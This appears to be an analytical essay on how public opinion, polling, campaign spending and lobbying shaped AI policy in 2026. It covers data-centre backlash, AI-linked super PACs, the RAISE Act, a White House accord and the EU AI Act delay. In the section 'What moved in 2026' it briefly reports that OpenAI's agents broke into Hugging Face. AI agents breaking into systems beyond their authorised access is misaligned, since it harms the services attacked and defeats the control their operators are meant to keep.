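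Some politicians changed course before anyone voted. Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. A politician who fears voters can change a policy even if the issue wouldn't have decided a single vote, so election results can understate the influence of public opinion. But an announced change may have little effect until someone checks whether it has been carried out. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found Texas still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic system.

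### One per cent or 56%?

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many news reports used the combined figure of 56%. This isn't directly comparable with Cygnal's 1%, because the questions differed. Cygnal's figure comes from a list of what drove people's votes, with AI at the bottom, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues crucial.

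A voter can truthfully rate prices, corruption and data centres as crucial in one poll, then name only prices in another that makes her choose. The ratings are more informative when compared with one another. In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, about half called high prices crucial, and slightly more than half said the same of government corruption. About a quarter called AI crucial, which is far fewer but not negligible.

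The agreement between the AP and NBC figures adds little confidence in them. The research firm SSRS conducted the AP Voter Poll for several news organisations, including NBC and CBS, so their reports probably describe the same survey.

When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Pollsters found the same combination of broad agreement and low priority before the election.

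### A reason for voting is not an effect on the vote

AI changed someone's vote only if that person would have voted differently, or stayed at home, had the candidates held the same position on AI. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI crucial and still vote as she always does. Another voter may not mention AI because he doesn't realise that an advertisement about electricity bills influenced him.

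Republicans are the clearest example. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, but that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

In the survey in The Conversation, 48% of people who opposed a local data centre intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap must exist because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres (76%, against 52% of Republicans). To better isolate the effect of opposition, the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, and found that opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic.

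The remaining link could run in either direction. Many Democratic candidates campaigned on data centres, so people who liked a candidate for other reasons may have adopted the candidate's view. Controlling for party doesn't remove this problem, because two independents with the same ideology can like different candidates. Anger about prices might also have turned people against both Republicans and data centres.

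Polls by advocacy groups need even more careful interpretation. The environmental group Climate Power reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A party can have such a lead on an issue and gain hardly any votes from it if the people who prefer its position would have supported it anyway.

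Demand Progress, the progressive group whose staff attended the New Orleans meeting, polled 2,257 likely voters in November 2025, while it was campaigning against a ban on state AI laws. Among Democrats, 61% said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted for such a ban, and 15% said more likely (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). The group's stake in the issue doesn't make the figures false, but saying "less likely" is an easy way to express disapproval and doesn't commit anyone to voting differently.

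Such poll answers don't always match election results. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports on another poll, by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which supports strong AI rules. Roughly three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI companies' political funds. Nationally, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by the pro-AI network Leading the Future won, but many were in safe seats, and voters often don't know who paid for an ad. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of the network's early ads, which praised a Texas candidate as a Trump conservative without mentioning AI.

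YouGov Blue ran a further poll for Demand Progress between 13 and 17 November 2026. Whatever its wording, a poll after an election can't fully recover what people were thinking when they voted, because they have since heard who won and read explanations of why. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would be better. An experiment could also show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, positions on AI and plans for the cost of living vary at random.

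### The $117 million campaign

Two networks of political funds spent heavily on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state laws, while Public First backs candidates who favour stricter regulation.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
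| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still undecided |
| New York primary involving Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

(The figures are from NDTV Profit, days after the vote.)

The success rates are weak evidence of which network persuaded more voters, because a fund can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who will win anyway. Leading the Future did this often. It lost its most prominent gamble of the general election, the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two allied committees spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham.

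Both networks focused on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. Advertising has a better chance of making a difference in a primary because fewer people vote and voters can't rely on party labels.

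Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. The industry spent money to defeat him, but the other side spent nearly twice as much to support him, so the industry's spending may not be why he lost. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that the first attacks had helped Bores, who was then far from the front of a crowded field. We can't tell from one race what would have happened without the money on either side.

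The victory also cost Leading the Future a second $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He had planned to match his earlier gift but withdrew after many of the company's employees objected. A fairly small number of people with influence over a donor may have achieved more than a shift of several points in a national poll would have.

The network's spending also did not reliably win candidates' agreement. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Legislators may still listen to donors when they write the details of laws.

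Some of the money supporting regulation comes from an AI company, so this is not a contest between the public and the AI industry. Public First Action, part of the pro-regulation network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). If Congress passes a law that these candidates support, it will be hard to tell how much of the influence came from voters and how much from a company that could accept the rules.

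### From a majority to a statute

The RAISE Act remains law despite its author's defeat. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A campaign can therefore punish a legislator without undoing the law, though it may deter other legislators from backing similar laws.

Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. Americans say they support independent safety standards, which are close to outside audits. But people in most other states want the same thing and have no such law, so national opinion can't explain why Illinois has one. The explanation has to include something that differs between states, such as who controls the legislature, who wrote the bill and which companies fought it.

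Majority support for oversight leaves much of a law's design undecided, as two California proposals show. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in court. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. A voter who wants "independent oversight" could support either approach or Illinois's. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required review to voluntary review, but nobody asked them whether a certificate should protect a company from lawsuits, and lobbyists have the most room to influence questions like that.

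The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fits public opinion least well. The president and six technology companies agreed on it without a vote in Congress, so it did not need the support of 60 senators, and any company that objected could decline to sign. Public pressure may have helped produce its provision for external auditors, but the need for the companies' consent limited how binding that provision was.

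Campaigners have had more success blocking legislation than passing it. After the Senate rejected the first federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025, its supporters tried to attach another to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. In its press release *Poll* (2025), Demand Progress says it led more than 250 organisations against this attempt and generated more than 61,000 petition actions. Congress left the ban out. The obstacles that make laws hard to pass helped the coalition this time. President Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

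### Europe postpones its rules

Even where people like the idea of regulation, officials may try to delay a law after it passes, as happened in the European Union. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, arguing partly that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. More than 100 civil-society organisations objected to the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules.

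The delay took effect in July 2026. The rules will now apply to some high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act's duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models had started to apply in August 2025. Those duties are closer to AI safety regulation, so the delay was a bigger defeat for people worried about unfair hiring software than for people worried about losing control of AI.

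In 2023, nearly all Germans wanted legal requirements for AI, but few had heard of the EU's planned rules. Repealing the whole act would probably set off a public argument, while moving a deadline because a standard is late may cause almost none. That fits Burstein's point about salience. But the standards really were late, and someone who wants AI regulated might accept waiting a year for rules that work, so the delay doesn't prove that companies overruled the public.

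### What moved in 2026

Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and pollsters have recorded only modest changes since then. Public opinion therefore can't by itself explain why a White House accord appeared in September 2026 and not two years earlier. Public concern may still have been necessary, since a president has little reason to be seen restraining an industry that people like.

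The incidents did change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more disclosures followed, and the accord came at the end of September, five weeks before the election. The incidents could have led to the accord in several ways. They may have convinced the companies that they needed better controls, or that a voluntary promise was the best way to avoid a law. They may also have frightened voters, which may in turn have alarmed the White House. Each explanation fits the accord's content and timing, and several could be true together.

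The effect of company consent is just as hard to isolate. California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after several large technology companies fought it, then a year later signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. But SB 53 also required much less. Anthropic's endorsement might have helped it pass, or legislators might have removed what Newsom disliked, which would have made both his signature and Anthropic's endorsement more likely.

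Public support most clearly affected the outcome in the local data-centre votes, where the public decided directly. The best evidence for coalitions is the two defeats of the ban on state laws, but the ban was unpopular and its supporters had to get it through Congress, so it might have failed without the coalitions.
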